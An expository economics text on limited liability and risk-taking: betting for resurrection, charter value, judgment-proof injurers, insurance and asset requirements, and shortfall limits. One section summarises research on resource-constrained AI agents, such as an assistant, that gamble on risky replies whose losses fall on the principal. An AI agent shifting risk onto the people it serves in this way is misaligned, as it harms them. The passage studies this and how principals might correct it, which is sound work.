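| Neither side | √x for gains, x for losses | Falls without limit | Yes |

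An agent whose utility is bounded only above always has the property, because a large enough loss outweighs all possible gains. An agent whose utility is bounded below lacks the property, as long as the agent has something to gain. When utility is bounded on both sides, a large enough multiple of a gamble takes the agent close to its best or worst possible utility, so its choice depends only on the probability of losing. The logistic agent at x = 2 accepts all sufficiently large multiples of a gamble if the chance of losing is below about 12%.

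An agent that is already as well off as it can be is an exception. Suppose its utility is 0 at its present wealth or above and −1 below that. This function is bounded on both sides, but the agent refuses every gamble with a chance of loss, because no gain could compensate for the possible loss. If it were poorer, it would take very unfavourable gambles to get back to its present wealth.

When utility is unbounded on both sides, an agent can be risk-seeking for losses and still be sensitive to large ones. Herdegen and colleagues consider an S-shaped function in which a gain of x raises utility by x^α and a loss of x lowers it by x^β, with both exponents between 0 and 1. The agent is sensitive to large losses exactly when α is less than β. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.8, it refuses a gamble with a 99% chance of winning and a 1% chance of losing the same amount only when the stakes exceed about 4.5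 million.

Hinnosaar's seller could still extract unlimited profits from this agent, because the disutility per dollar of a payment of T is T^(−0.2), which approaches zero as T grows. An agent that is sensitive to large losses refuses when its losses grow and their probability stays the same. The seller avoids this by making the payment less likely as it gets larger.

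## When does an agent near its floor stake everything?

The agent could not choose the stakes in the coin flips described so far. In *Risk-Taking Behavior with Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, Gollier, Koehl and Rochet (1996) let a risk-averse firm with limited liability choose how much to invest in a risky project. The firm never invests less than it would under full liability. Below a critical level of wealth, it invests as much as it can, which Gollier and colleagues call betting for resurrection.

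### Choosing the stake

Suppose the square-root agent has 100 and can bet any amount on a fair coin. For stakes up to 100, it bears the whole loss, so a larger bet only adds risk. Its expected utility falls from 10 with no bet to 7.07 with a stake of 100. Above 100, raising the stake increases what the agent can win but not what it can lose. With a stake of x, its expected utility is ½√(100 + x), which returns to 10 when x is 300. The agent therefore prefers any stake above 300 to no bet.

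The square root has no upper limit, so a still larger stake is always better. This holds at any level of wealth, because the agent gains from any stake of more than three times what it owns. Unless a lender, an exchange or a regulator caps the bet, the agent has no best stake.

An upper bound on utility can prevent this. Suppose utility is w/(w + 100), where w is net wealth. It equals 0.5 at a wealth of 100 and stays below 1 however rich the agent becomes. If the agent stakes more than its wealth on a 50% chance of winning, its expected utility is below 0.5 no matter how large the prize. An agent with 100 or more therefore refuses every such stake, and it refuses smaller ones because it is risk-averse. A poorer agent with no cap on its bets still wants ever larger stakes.

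Suppose the square-root agent has wealth w and can bet at most 800. Betting nothing gives it a utility of √w, and betting 800 gives it an expected utility of ½√(w + 800). The two are equal when w is about 267. Above that level the agent bets nothing, and below it the agent bets the full 800. No intermediate stake is ever best, because expected utility first falls as the stake grows and then rises.

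The odds can be well below even. At a wealth of 100, the agent takes the 800 bet with only a 40% chance of winning, since 0.4 × √900 is 12. On average:

- The agent's own wealth rises by 260, from 100 to 360.
- Others lose 420, because they bear 700 of the loss 60% of the time.
- The total falls by 160.

The agent would refuse only if its chance of winning were below a third.

Even a rich agent bets something when the odds favour it. With a 60% chance of winning, an agent with square-root utility that bears its own losses stakes about 38% of its wealth. An agent with 500 stakes 192 with or without limited liability, but an agent with 400 stakes 800 with limited liability and 154 without it.

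| Chance of winning | Stake above the critical wealth | Critical wealth if the largest stake is 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Nothing | 152 |
| 50% | Nothing | 267 |
| 60% | 38% of wealth | 424 |

Limited liability never lowers the agent's best stake. At each stake, the floor raises expected utility by the amount the agent's debts would otherwise have reduced it. A larger stake makes those debts larger, so this benefit never shrinks as the stake grows. A stake smaller than the best one under full liability therefore gains no more from the floor than that one does, so it is still no better.

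### The floor as a free put option

A put option gives its holder the right to sell something at a fixed price. If the thing loses value, whoever sold the option bears the fall below that price. Limited liability works in the same way. If V is gross wealth and the floor is at zero, then

max(V, 0) = V + max(−V, 0)

The left-hand side is the agent's net wealth. The last term is the payoff of a put option on its gross wealth with a strike price of zero. The option pays nothing while the agent is solvent and covers the whole shortfall otherwise. Creditors or accident victims supply this option, often without charging for it.

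An option becomes more valuable as the range of possible outcomes widens, because its holder gets the benefit of extreme outcomes on one side and ignores them on the other. An agent that chooses its own stake can therefore choose how much its option is worth. For the agent with 100 and a fair coin:

| Stake | Average payoff of the put | Agent's average wealth | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
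| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 0 | 100 | 93 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 300 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 800 | 350 | 450 | 225 |

The agent accepts a stake of 800 because the option adds 350 to its average wealth and its dislike of the uncertainty takes away only 225.

### Betting everything on one coin

Gollier and colleagues also consider a firm that can divide its money among several risky assets. They find that limited liability may lead the firm to put everything into inefficient assets, meaning that another portfolio offers a higher average return for the same variance. Under standard theory, an investor who cares only about the average and variance of returns picks an efficient portfolio.

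Suppose the agent with 100 can stake 800 on one fair coin or 400 on each of two independent fair coins. Both choices have an average gain of zero, but splitting the stake halves the variance. With two coins, the agent has a 25% chance of ending with 900, a 50% chance of keeping its 100 and a 25% chance of ending with nothing. Its expected utility is 12.5, compared with 15 for the single coin.

The agent would even choose a single bet of 800 with a 42% chance of winning over the split. That bet has an expected utility of 12.6, although it loses 128 on average and has almost twice the variance of the two fair bets. Diversification protects an investor against very bad outcomes, but this agent's creditors already provide that protection, and diversifying halves the agent's chance of ending with 900.

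### When new capital reduces risk

In the example with a 60% chance of winning and a maximum stake of 800, the effect of extra capital on a poor firm's gambling depends on how much the firm receives.

| Wealth after new capital | Stake | Average loss to others |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (none added) | 800 | 280 |
| 400 | 800 | 160 |
| 450 | 173 | 0 |
| 900 | 346 | 0 |

An injection of 300 leaves the stake unchanged, although the firm now bears more of the loss itself. Another 50 takes the firm past the critical wealth of 424, and its stake falls by more than three-quarters. Further capital then increases the stake again.

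This last increase is a wealth effect, unrelated to the floor. Absolute risk aversion, −u″(w)/u′(w), measures an agent's reluctance to risk a given number of dollars. For square-root utility it is 1/(2w), so it falls as wealth grows. Economists usually assume that real investors are similar, so a rich person minds a $1,000 gamble less than a poor person does. In the 1993 version of their paper, Gollier and colleagues show that additional equity is guaranteed to reduce a firm's exposure to risk only when absolute risk aversion stays constant or rises with wealth.

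The probability of failure depends on the ratio of exposure to wealth, because a richer firm can absorb larger losses. If a firm invests all its wealth in a project, it fails when the project loses the amount invested. If it invests half its wealth, it fails only when the project loses at least twice the amount invested, which is possible when the project can create debts of its own. Above the critical wealth, the square-root agent keeps this ratio constant because its relative risk aversion is constant. Gollier and colleagues find that if relative risk aversion falls with wealth, new equity raises the probability of failure. Anyone supplying capital to a weak bank therefore needs to know how its owners' relative risk aversion changes with wealth, as well as how far the bank is from its floor.

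### An agent that can plunder

So far the agent has made one bet and then settled its accounts. An insolvent agent with more time can keep betting and can spend other people's money. Muraviev and Rogers (2013), in *Utilities bounded below*, study an agent that does both.

The starting point is a problem that Robert Merton made famous, in which an investor divides wealth between a safe asset and a risky one and decides how much to consume. The investor's wealth may never go below zero, and consumption shrinks as wealth approaches that limit. Rogers (2013), in *Optimal Investment*, considers this implausible, because a person facing starvation would beg, borrow or steal. In his example, the worst that could happen to a thief is jail, and the sentence is the same for $2,000 as for $2 million.

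The agent in the model can therefore let its wealth go negative. While it is insolvent, somebody may review its finances at any moment, and a review ends in jail, which has a large but finite disutility K. The agent maximizes its discounted utility from consumption up to that point, minus the discounted value of K. Reviews arrive at random at the rate

b|w|^m + aθ²

where w is the agent's wealth, θ is the amount it holds in the risky asset, and a, b and m are positive constants. Reviews of a solvent agent have no consequences, so the model leaves them out.

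Each term in the formula closes a loophole. Without the first, an insolvent agent could sell the risky asset, which would eliminate any chance of a review, and live on borrowed money forever. Without the second, it could take a position in the risky asset so large that its wealth would swing violently, then stop as soon as it was solvent again, like a gambler who doubles the bet after every loss until a win recovers everything. Rogers rules this out by assuming that large positions attract regulators' attention.

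Rogers computes the solution for K = 60, b = 10 and m = 2. When its wealth is −3.5, the agent holds about 20 in the risky asset, as much as a solvent agent with a wealth of about 50. The risky asset has the higher average return, so the insolvent agent is gambling on becoming solvent again. The agent's consumption rate never exceeds about 2 over the range of positive wealth that Rogers plots, but it is above 1,000 by the time wealth has fallen to −2. Muraviev and Rogers describe an agent that gradually gives up hope of becoming honest again and plunders as much as it can before getting caught. Very wealthy agents behave almost exactly like Merton's investor.

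The punishment does little to stop this because its effect fades when the agent most needs restraining. As wealth falls, the agent's expected future utility approaches −60, the value of being in jail, so a review can barely lower it further. At a wealth of −2, reviews already arrive at a rate of at least 40 per unit of time, so the agent has little time to enjoy anything it does not spend immediately.

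The scale of the plunder depends on the unusual assumption that an insolvent agent can keep borrowing or stealing as fast as it likes until a review occurs. Real lenders would usually cut it off sooner. Agents can also gamble in less extreme settings. *Optimal Consumption and Investment Policies Allowing Consumption Constraints and Bankruptcy* considers an investor whose risky asset has the same average return as the safe one, so a risk-averse person would ordinarily have no reason to hold the risky one. The investor's utility from consumption is strictly concave, and there may be a minimum amount the investor must consume. Even so, the utility of wealth can be convex over some ranges, where the investor seeks risk. One reason might be that a poor investor who must keep spending will eventually go bankrupt by playing safe, but might avoid bankruptcy by gambling.

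### Something left to lose

Time can also make an agent more careful. An agent that goes bankrupt today may lose its future earnings, and no creditor bears that loss for it. Suppose that staying in business is worth an additional F in utility to the square-root agent with 100. It accepts a fair coin flip for 800 only if

½(30 + F) > 10 + F

which means only if F is less than 10. If its future is worth more to it than its present wealth, it refuses the bet. At a 40% chance of winning, an F of 3.4 is enough to make it refuse. Economists who study banks call this kind of future value charter value, because a failed bank loses its charter, the licence that allows it to earn profits.

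Charter value usually comes from profitable opportunities the firm expects to have later. Berg and Heider (2024), in *Leverage and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, show that a firm can become cautious without them. In their model, the owner is risk-neutral and has limited liability, and lenders cannot control which project the owner chooses. But the lenders understand the owner's incentives and set their terms accordingly, so the owner pays for the put option that limited liability provides.

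For example, an owner might put 10 into a project that costs 80 and borrow the other 70. The safe version returns 80, and the risky version returns 60 or 100 with equal probability. Bankruptcy costs another 10. If lenders trusted the owner to choose the safe version, they would ask for a repayment of 70. The owner would then make 10 from the safe version and an average of 15 from the risky one, and would choose the risky one. The lenders foresee this and ask for 90. They receive 90 if the project succeeds and 50 after bankruptcy costs if it fails, which averages 70. The owner then makes only 5 on average, compared with 10 from the safe version at a repayment of 70, and so bears the expected bankruptcy cost of 5.

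The example can be extended with an earlier period in which the firm has assets of 100, funded by 30 of the owner's equity and 70 of debt that it must refinance after one period. The owner again chooses between a safe project and one that adds or subtracts 20.

- If the owner gambles and wins, assets are 120 and equity is 50.
- If the owner gambles and loses, assets are 80, equity is 10, and the owner is in the position just described, with an average payoff of 5.
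- If the owner plays safe, equity remains 30 and the firm can borrow cheaply again.

Gambling is therefore worth 27.5 on average, and playing safe is worth 30. The owner would turn down the risky project even if its average return were higher by less than 2.5. Berg and Heider point out that this kind of caution is wasteful too.

The outcome depends on how much equity the firm has at the start. With these figures, their results imply the following choices in the first period:

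| Owner's equity at the start | Debt due after one period | Debt due after two periods |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or more | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| 20 to 40 | Safe | Risky |
| 7.5 to 20 | Risky | Risky |
| Below 7.5 | No loan | No loan |

Short-term debt makes the owner of a firm with medium debt cautious, because the next lenders will charge more if the first project fails. Long-term lenders set their terms only once, so the owner cannot earn better terms by being careful. An owner with equity of 20 to 40 prefers short-term debt when given the choice. A firm with very little equity has already lost access to safe, cheap debt and gambles whether its debt is short-term or long-term.

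Berg and Heider assume that the firm cannot sell assets to pay off its debts and that its projects make no profit on average, so it cannot expect profits to cover the debts either. They conclude that risk is lowest at medium levels of debt. This matches the pattern they find among American and European firms, though other things could explain that pattern.

An employer can deliberately give an agent future pay to protect. Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2010) study a risk-neutral agent with limited liability whose unseen effort makes large, rare losses less likely. The employer cannot fine the agent for a loss the agent could never repay, but it can withhold future pay. Under the best contract, the agent is paid only after a long enough period without losses. A loss immediately suspends payments, further losses stop new investment, and a long run of bad results makes the firm shrink, which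 reduces the damage that an agent with little future pay at stake could do.

### Agents that stop when their resources run out

In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) combine the two effects of time in a single model. They have in mind AI agents that act for a human principal, the person whose goals the agent should serve. The model is a survival bandit. In an ordinary bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards. In the survival version, the rewards add to or subtract from a budget, and the agent must stop for good if the budget reaches zero.

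With a budget of b, the agent cannot lose more than b, so a reward of R counts as max(−b, R). The value of an action to the agent has two parts:

- the average reward, with losses cut off at b
- the average value of the remaining rounds, which is zero if the agent does not survive

The first part favours risk because the agent's liability is limited, and the second favours caution. The agent has no built-in preference for either, since its task is to maximize total reward.

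In one example, an AI assistant is talking to a person with limited patience. The budget is the person's accumulated satisfaction, and the conversation ends when it runs out. A satisfying reply adds 10 and a neutral one adds 1. A disappointing reply subtracts 20, and a very disappointing one subtracts 100. The assistant has three options. With one round left and a budget of 10, their average values are as follows:

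| Action | Possible results | True average | Average to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 90% +10, 10% −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Give an extremely detailed answer | 95% +10, 5% −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant gives the extremely detailed answer, although the moderate one has a better true average. It would do the same in the last round at any budget below 50. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call a choice risk-seeking when it has the highest average reward counting only the good results and ignoring how bad the others are. The usual definition depends on the shape of a utility curve, but here both definitions describe the same effect of a floor.

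Ruin takes more future reward from the agent when more rounds remain. If 200 rounds remain and each is worth about 7, a 5% chance of ending the conversation reduces expected reward by about 70. Starting from a budget of 10, the assistant could instead ask for more detail eleven times, until its budget was large enough to survive a disappointing moderate answer. It would give up about 66 in reward by doing so, slightly less than the risky answer's expected loss from ruin. In the computed solution, the assistant stops choosing the risky answer at a horizon between 100 and 200 rounds. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more generally that agents with small budgets take risks when little time remains and can put survival first when the horizon is long. An agent with a large enough budget chooses the action with the best true average.

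The agent may make choices the principal doesn't want when the principal has to bear the part of a loss that the agent cannot cover. In the table, the principal cares about the true averages, so it loses 2.5 on average from the assistant's choice. Attaching a larger penalty to the very bad result would not prevent this at a budget of 10, because the agent treats −100 and −1,000 alike when both exceed what it can lose.

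Rewarding an alternative works better. If the principal raised the reward for a neutral reply from 1 to more than 9, the assistant would ask for more detail instead. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a principal can always steer the agent away from a bad result in this way if another action shares no results with the dangerous one. They add that if the assistant could not ask for more detail, no change in rewards would rule out the very bad result at low budgets. That claim seems too strong, at least for the last round. If an ordinary disappointing reply counted as +1 instead of −20, the moderate answer would be worth 9.1 to the agent, which is more than 9. But the principal would then be rewarding the assistant for disappointing people, which could easily cause other problems.

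Even when a principal and an agent have the same liability, the agent may take too much risk for the principal if its planning horizon is shorter. The principal may care about the next 200 rounds while the agent plans only a few rounds ahead, perhaps because longer plans take too much computation. The agent then gambles with later rounds that matter to the principal but that it ignores. Lengthening the agent's horizon can correct this. The required extension is roughly proportional to the value of the agent's present plan divided by the difference in survival probability between the safer action and the riskier one, so an agent may need to look very far ahead to prefer an action that is only slightly safer. This estimate assumes that the agent knows all the probabilities and manages only one resource, so a principal could not rely on it for an agent that is still learning what its actions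 do.

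## Does an agent that cannot pay take too little care?

So far the agent has chosen which gambles to accept and how much to stake. A driver or the owner of a chemical plant more often chooses how much care to take, which affects how likely a ruinous loss is. Shavell modelled this choice in his 1986 paper on judgment-proof injurers. An injurer with assets y might cause harm H, which exceeds y. Care costing x lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), but each extra unit of care lowers it by less than the one before.

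The efficient level of care minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)H. Under strict liability, injurers must pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. But they cannot pay more than they own, so a risk-neutral injurer minimizes

x + p(x) × min(y, H)

Suppose an accident causes harm of 200 and has probability 1/(2(1 + x)), where x is the amount spent on care. Without any care, the probability is 50%. The efficient amount of care is 9, which reduces the probability to 5% and gives a total expected cost of 9 + 10 = 19. An injurer whose assets y are too small to cover the harm spends √(y/2) − 1 on care, or nothing if y is below 2.

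| Assets | Care | Probability of an accident | Injurer's expected cost | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 1 | 100 |
| 18 | 2 | 16.7% | 5 | 35.3 |
| 50 | 4 | 10% | 9 | 24 |
| 98 | 6 | 7.1% | 13 | 20.3 |
| 200 or more | 9 | 5% | 19 | 19 |

An injurer with assets of 50 stops at 4 units of care because a fifth would save it only 0.83 in expected damages. That fifth unit would lower the probability of harm from 10% to 8.3% and reduce expected harm by 3.33. Shavell proves that even risk-averse injurers take no care if their assets are low enough.

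The injurer may also take up activities that do more harm than good. With assets of 50, it expects to bear a cost of 9, so it goes ahead if the activity is worth more than 9 to it, even though the total cost is 24. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

### Why negligence rules work for poorer injurers

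Under a negligence rule, injurers are liable only if they took less than due care. Suppose the courts set due care at the efficient level of 9. An injurer with assets of 50 can spend 4 on care and expect to pay 5 in damages, or spend 9 on care and owe nothing, so both options cost 9. Richer injurers prefer to take due care, while poorer ones behave as they would under strict liability. The negligence rule therefore produces efficient care from injurers whose assets are as little as a quarter of the harm, whereas strict liability requires assets equal to the full harm of 200.

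The negligence rule works better than strict liability because an injurer that takes due care owes nothing. If an injurer with assets of 98 raises its care from 6 to the due level of 9, its expected damages fall from 7 to 4.9 under strict liability, and that saving of 2.1 is less than the extra 3 spent on care. Under negligence, its expected damages fall to zero, so it saves 7.

But a careful injurer then ignores the accidents that still happen, which cause expected harm of 10 in the example. Under negligence, even a rich injurer will therefore take up an activity that is worth 12 to it and costs 19 in total.

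The advantage of a negligence rule also depends on making careless injurers pay for every accident. Stremitzer and Tabbach (2009), in *Insolvency and Biased Standards*, point out that the law usually requires the carelessness to have caused the harm. In their example, a cricket ground's owner should have built a 10-foot fence but built a 9-foot one. The owner is liable if a ball crosses between 9 and 10 feet and hurts somebody, but not if it crosses above 10 feet, because a proper fence would not have stopped it.

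If courts can always tell whether due care would have prevented an accident, the negligence rule loses its advantage over strict liability. Suppose an injurer with assets of 50 spends 4 on care. It has a 10% chance of an accident, but only a 5% chance of one that due care would have prevented, and it is liable only for that kind. Carelessness therefore costs it 4 + 5% of 50 = 6.5, compared with 9 for due care. In this example, every injurer with assets below 200 chooses the same care as under strict liability.

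Usually nobody can tell whether due care would have prevented a particular accident. Stremitzer and Tabbach favour proportional liability, which multiplies the damages by the probability that carelessness caused the accident. For the injurer with care of 4, that probability is 50%, so it owes 100. It can pay only 50 whether it owes 100 or 200, so the negligence rule again works for assets down to 50. Stremitzer and Tabbach find that proportional liability also causes less distortion than full damages when courts set the standard of due care too high.

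### Paying for care and damages from one pocket

Shavell assumed that taking care doesn't use up money that could otherwise pay damages. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, call this a two-pocket model, because the injurer seems to have one pocket for damages and another for care. The model fits care that takes effort rather than money, such as paying attention while driving, and it fits injurers whose liability has a legal limit. In a one-pocket model, every dollar spent on care leaves a dollar less for victims, as when a railway pays for crossing gates.

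Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that an injurer who pays for care and damages out of the same wealth may take too much care as well as too little. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain the excess care as the result of a subsidy. If an accident would take everything the injurer has left, each dollar spent on care reduces the damages the injurer would pay by a dollar, so it costs the injurer only 1 − p dollars on average, where p is the probability of an accident.

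Suppose the injurer in the example has assets of 205 and has spent 9 on care. It has 196 left, slightly less than the harm. A little more care lowers the probability of an accident by about half a percentage point per unit.

- For society, each extra unit of care costs 1 and saves 0.005 × 200 = 1, so 9 is the right place to stop.
- For the injurer, the unit effectively costs 0.95 and saves 0.005 × 196 = 0.98, so it continues to about 9.15.

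| Assets | Care with two pockets | Care with one pocket |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 4.05 |
| 98 | 6 | 6.04 |
| 199 | 8.97 | 9 |
| 205 | 9 | 9.15 |
| 209 | 9 | 9.25 |
| 210 | 9 | 9 |

An injurer with 209 could spend the efficient 9 on care and still pay the full 200. It prefers to spend slightly more on care, which leaves it slightly short of 200 if an accident happens. When its wealth is just above 209, paying in full becomes cheaper and care drops back to 9.

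Excessive care wastes at most about 0.006 in this example, while an injurer with assets of 50 wastes almost 5 by taking too little care. Van 't Veld and Hutchinson (2009), in *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents*, similarly find that excessive care arises only under quite specific assumptions, and that even then the excess is likely to be too small to matter.

Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest also claim that the poorest injurers take less care when spending on care reduces the money they have left to pay damages than when it doesn't, because they have so little to spend. This seems to be a mistake, because their own formula gives that result only where a 1% increase in spending on care lowers the probability of an accident by more than 1%, and the first small amounts of care cannot lower it that much.

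Negligence keeps its advantage over strict liability when the agent pays for care and damages from the same assets. In the example, it produces efficient care once assets reach about 54, compared with 209 under strict liability. It also removes the reason to take excessive care, since anyone who takes due care owes nothing.

Legal costs can give a poor injurer a different reason to spend money on care. Miceli and Segerson note that victims will not sue if legal costs would use up everything the injurer has left. Suppose liability is strict and each side's legal costs are 5. An injurer with 10 or less takes no care and is never sued. One with 13.9 spends 3.9 on care because nobody will sue over the remaining 10. That is almost as much as an injurer with 50 spends. For one with 14.1, avoiding lawsuits this way is too expensive, so the injurer spends only about 1.75 and risks being sued.

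### Making accidents rarer or less harmful

Excessive care can arise only when care makes accidents less likely. Lifeboats and seat belts make accidents less harmful, and an injurer that could not pay even the reduced damages gains nothing from such precautions. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest give the example of an injurer with assets of 100 and a 10% chance of an accident. If it cuts its precautions and the harm rises from 120 to 240, the damages it expects to pay remain 10. The one-pocket subsidy does not make these precautions worthwhile for the injurer, because it refunds only part of their cost and they bring the injurer no other benefit.

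Such an injurer therefore takes either efficient care or none. Suppose a ferry has a 10% chance of sinking, and lifeboats costing 5 would reduce the harm from 300 to 100. With lifeboats, the owner's expected cost is 5 + 10 = 15. Without them, it is a tenth of the owner's assets, so an owner with less than 150 doesn't buy them. An owner with 140 could pay for both the lifeboats and the remaining harm, but risks bankruptcy instead because the expected cost is only 14. The total expected cost, including victims' uncompensated losses, is then 30 instead of 15.

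An injurer who can take both kinds of care may replace one with the other. Suppose a ship's owner has assets of 162. A wreck would cause harm of 200 without lifeboats and 128 with them, and the lifeboats cost 3. Spending on radar lowers the probability of a wreck by the same formula as before.

| | Spending on radar | Spending on lifeboats | Owner's expected cost | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
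| Efficient care | 7 | 3 | 18 | 18 |
| Owner's choice | 8 | 0 | 17 | 19.1 |

The owner spends too much on radar and nothing on lifeboats, even when the money for precautions is separate from the money for damages. Radar makes the owner less likely to lose everything, while lifeboats would mostly benefit the victims.

Many precautions, such as driving more slowly, make accidents both rarer and less severe. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest find that care of this kind can be excessive only if, at the efficient level, another dollar of care reduces the harm by less than a dollar. They warn that policies designed simply to increase care may achieve nothing or make matters worse. The warning is more convincing for owners who choose the wrong mix of precautions than for those who spend slightly too much. In an earlier paper, *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (2003), they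 recommend a negligence rule for both kinds of precaution.

### Requiring a minimum level of assets

A government that cannot observe how careful people are may still be able to check what they own. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, studies a rule that bars people from a risky activity unless their assets reach a set level. The rule excludes the people who would take the least care and who have the least reason to consider the harm when deciding whether to take part, but it doesn't make anyone more careful.

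It also excludes some people who should take part. In the first example, an injurer with assets of 50 causes a total expected cost of 24. If the activity is worth between 9 and 24 to the injurer, exclusion prevents a net loss to society, because the injurer would otherwise go ahead. If the activity is worth 40, exclusion destroys a net benefit of 16.

Shavell assumes that people's gains from the activity are unrelated to their wealth. He shows that some minimum is then worthwhile if and only if the average gain is less than the expected harm when nobody takes care (100 in the example). The best minimum is always below the full harm, because people who own almost enough to pay in full already behave almost efficiently. Excluding them would prevent very little waste, and some of them would have gained a lot.

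Excluding agents that cannot cover their losses is costly when accidents are rare. In 1986 Shavell described a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but had expected losses of only about $100,000. Requiring owners to have $2 million in assets would exclude those who had less but were willing to pay the $100,000.

### Requiring insurance

Shavell studies a compulsory insurance rule under which an injurer's cover and remaining assets must together reach a required amount. Injurers who would otherwise refuse fairly priced insurance then have to buy it. If insurers can observe how much care injurers take, they charge careful ones less, which restores the incentive that the lack of assets removed.

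Suppose the required amount is the full harm of 200. An injurer with assets of 50 then buys cover of about 158 for a premium of about 8, which leaves it with 42 of its own money. It raises its care from 4 to 9. Its expected cost is 19, so it takes part only if the activity is worth more than that to it.

The rule shuts out anyone who cannot afford the premium. In the example, full cover costs 10, so people with assets below 10 cannot take part, even if they would gain far more than the harm they would cause. Driving might be worth a great deal to someone with no money, and a new business might earn its profits only later. Shavell therefore concludes that the best requirement may be less than full cover. The problem is smaller for firms that can borrow against their future profits.

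When insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement is always better than the best asset minimum. Suppose the government has set an asset minimum of 9. It could instead require that insurance cover and assets total 162. Somebody with assets of 9 would pay a premium of exactly 9 to meet that requirement, so both rules exclude the same people. But the injurer with assets of 50 takes a care level of 4 under the asset minimum and 8 under the insurance requirement.

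### When insurers cannot observe care

If the premium doesn't depend on care, insurance usually makes people less careful, partly because the insurer pays damages they would otherwise have paid themselves. Shavell adds that paying the premium itself weakens the incentive to take care for injurers who would lose everything in an accident even with insurance. Someone with assets of $200,000 who pays a premium of $30,000 has only $170,000 left to lose.

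In the example, if cover and assets must together reach 200, an insurer needs a premium of at least about 24 to break even on the injurer with assets of 50. After paying it, the injurer has only 26 left to lose and takes care of about 2.6, compared with 4 when uninsured. The probability of an accident rises from 10% to 14%, and the total expected cost rises from 24 to about 30.5. But the injurer now bears that whole cost, through the premium and its remaining assets, so it takes part only if the activity is worth at least that much to it.

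Requiring insurance can be better than setting an asset minimum if care makes little difference to the probability of harm. Shavell supposes that an activity has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, and that people gain either 5 or 15 from it. An asset minimum has to be 50 to deter those who would gain only 5. A full insurance requirement also deters them, but it allows anyone with assets of at least 10 who would gain 15 to take part.

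In his example for the opposite case, people have assets of 20 or 50, and care costing 2.49 lowers the probability of the same harm from 15% to 10%. Without insurance, the richer group takes care because it saves them 2.50. The poorer group would save only 1, so they take no care, and the government does best to exclude them. But an insurance requirement high enough to keep them out also forces the richer group to buy cover, and paying the premium leaves them with too little at stake to take care. The example proves that an asset minimum can be better, but because the cost and benefit of care differ by only 0.01, it is weak evidence of how often an asset minimum will be better.

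Governments can also ban liability insurance. This may make risk-averse injurers more careful, because they can no longer pay an insurer to bear the risk. In 1986 Shavell noted that the Soviet Union banned it, apparently fearing that insurance would weaken deterrence. But a ban may also stop people from doing useful things. Shavell suspected, for example, that too few teenagers would drive if they could not buy insurance.

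There is some evidence that compulsory car insurance makes drivers less careful, even though they also want to avoid injuring themselves. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied American states from 1970 to 1998, when most of them made insurance compulsory. They used the new laws to isolate changes in the number of uninsured drivers that were unrelated to other influences on road deaths, and found that deaths rose when more drivers had insurance.

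This method works only if the laws affect deaths through insurance alone. Cohen and Dehejia expect drivers who remain uninsured to become more careful once driving without insurance is illegal, which would hide some of the harm done by insurance. They note that an earlier study had found no significant effect on death rates. *On the Road Again* uses data from 1982 to 2006 and finds that increases in the minimum cover states require are associated with higher death rates.

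## Which rules restrain an agent that does not bear its worst losses?

New capital and compulsory insurance change what an agent stands to lose. Banks and their supervisors also limit risk directly, by capping how much a portfolio may lose in bad cases. They commonly measure this loss with value at risk and expected shortfall. Value at risk at the 5% level is the smallest amount that the loss has at most a 5% chance of exceeding. Expected shortfall at the 5% level is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

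| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| Gain of 10 | 94% |
| Loss of 20 | 3% |
| Loss of 100 | 2% |
| Loss of 500 | 1% |

This portfolio loses money in 6% of cases but loses more than 20 in only 3%, so its value at risk is 20. The worst 5% of cases include all the losses of 500 and 100 and two-thirds of the losses of 20. The expected shortfall is therefore (1 × 500 + 2 × 100 + 2 × 20)/5 = 148. If the worst loss were 5,000 instead of 500, value at risk would still be 20, but expected shortfall would rise to 1,048.

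The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, endorsed expected shortfall in 2012–2013. Expected shortfall is stricter than value at risk because it is never lower at the same confidence level. But it weights losses by their probability, so a 1% chance of losing 500 adds as much as a 0.001% chance of losing 500,000. A trader whose own losses are capped may mind the second risk much less than the first.

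### How a trader can get around a shortfall limit

Armstrong and Brigo call a utility function risk-seeking in the left tail if u(x) > −c|x|^η for all losses beyond some size, where c is positive and η is between 0 and 1. For example, if a loss of size L lowers utility by √L, a loss 100 times larger lowers it only 10 times as much. Every utility function that is bounded below meets the definition, whether the bound is external or intrinsic.

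Their theorem concerns a trader who has a fixed budget and chooses a payoff for some future date. The market is complete, so the trader can buy or sell any payoff that depends on the state of the market at that date. Here, "state price" means the price of a claim that pays 1 in a given state, divided by that state's probability (leaving interest aside). State prices average 1, but they are usually higher for crashes, because people pay more for protection against a crash than it returns on average. The theorem assumes that state prices have no upper limit.

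Under these assumptions, a trader who is risk-seeking in the left tail can get arbitrarily close to the highest value their utility function can take, even under an expected-shortfall limit or the weaker value-at-risk limit.

To prove this, Armstrong and Brigo consider a payoff that gains k in almost every state but loses D in the states with the highest prices, which have a small total probability a. Suppose that expected shortfall at level p may not exceed R.

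- **The limit:** The worst cases consist of the disaster and some cases in which the trader gains k, so the average loss in them is [aD − (p − a)k]/p. This equals R when D = [pR + (p − a)k]/a. The permitted loss therefore grows roughly in proportion to 1/a.
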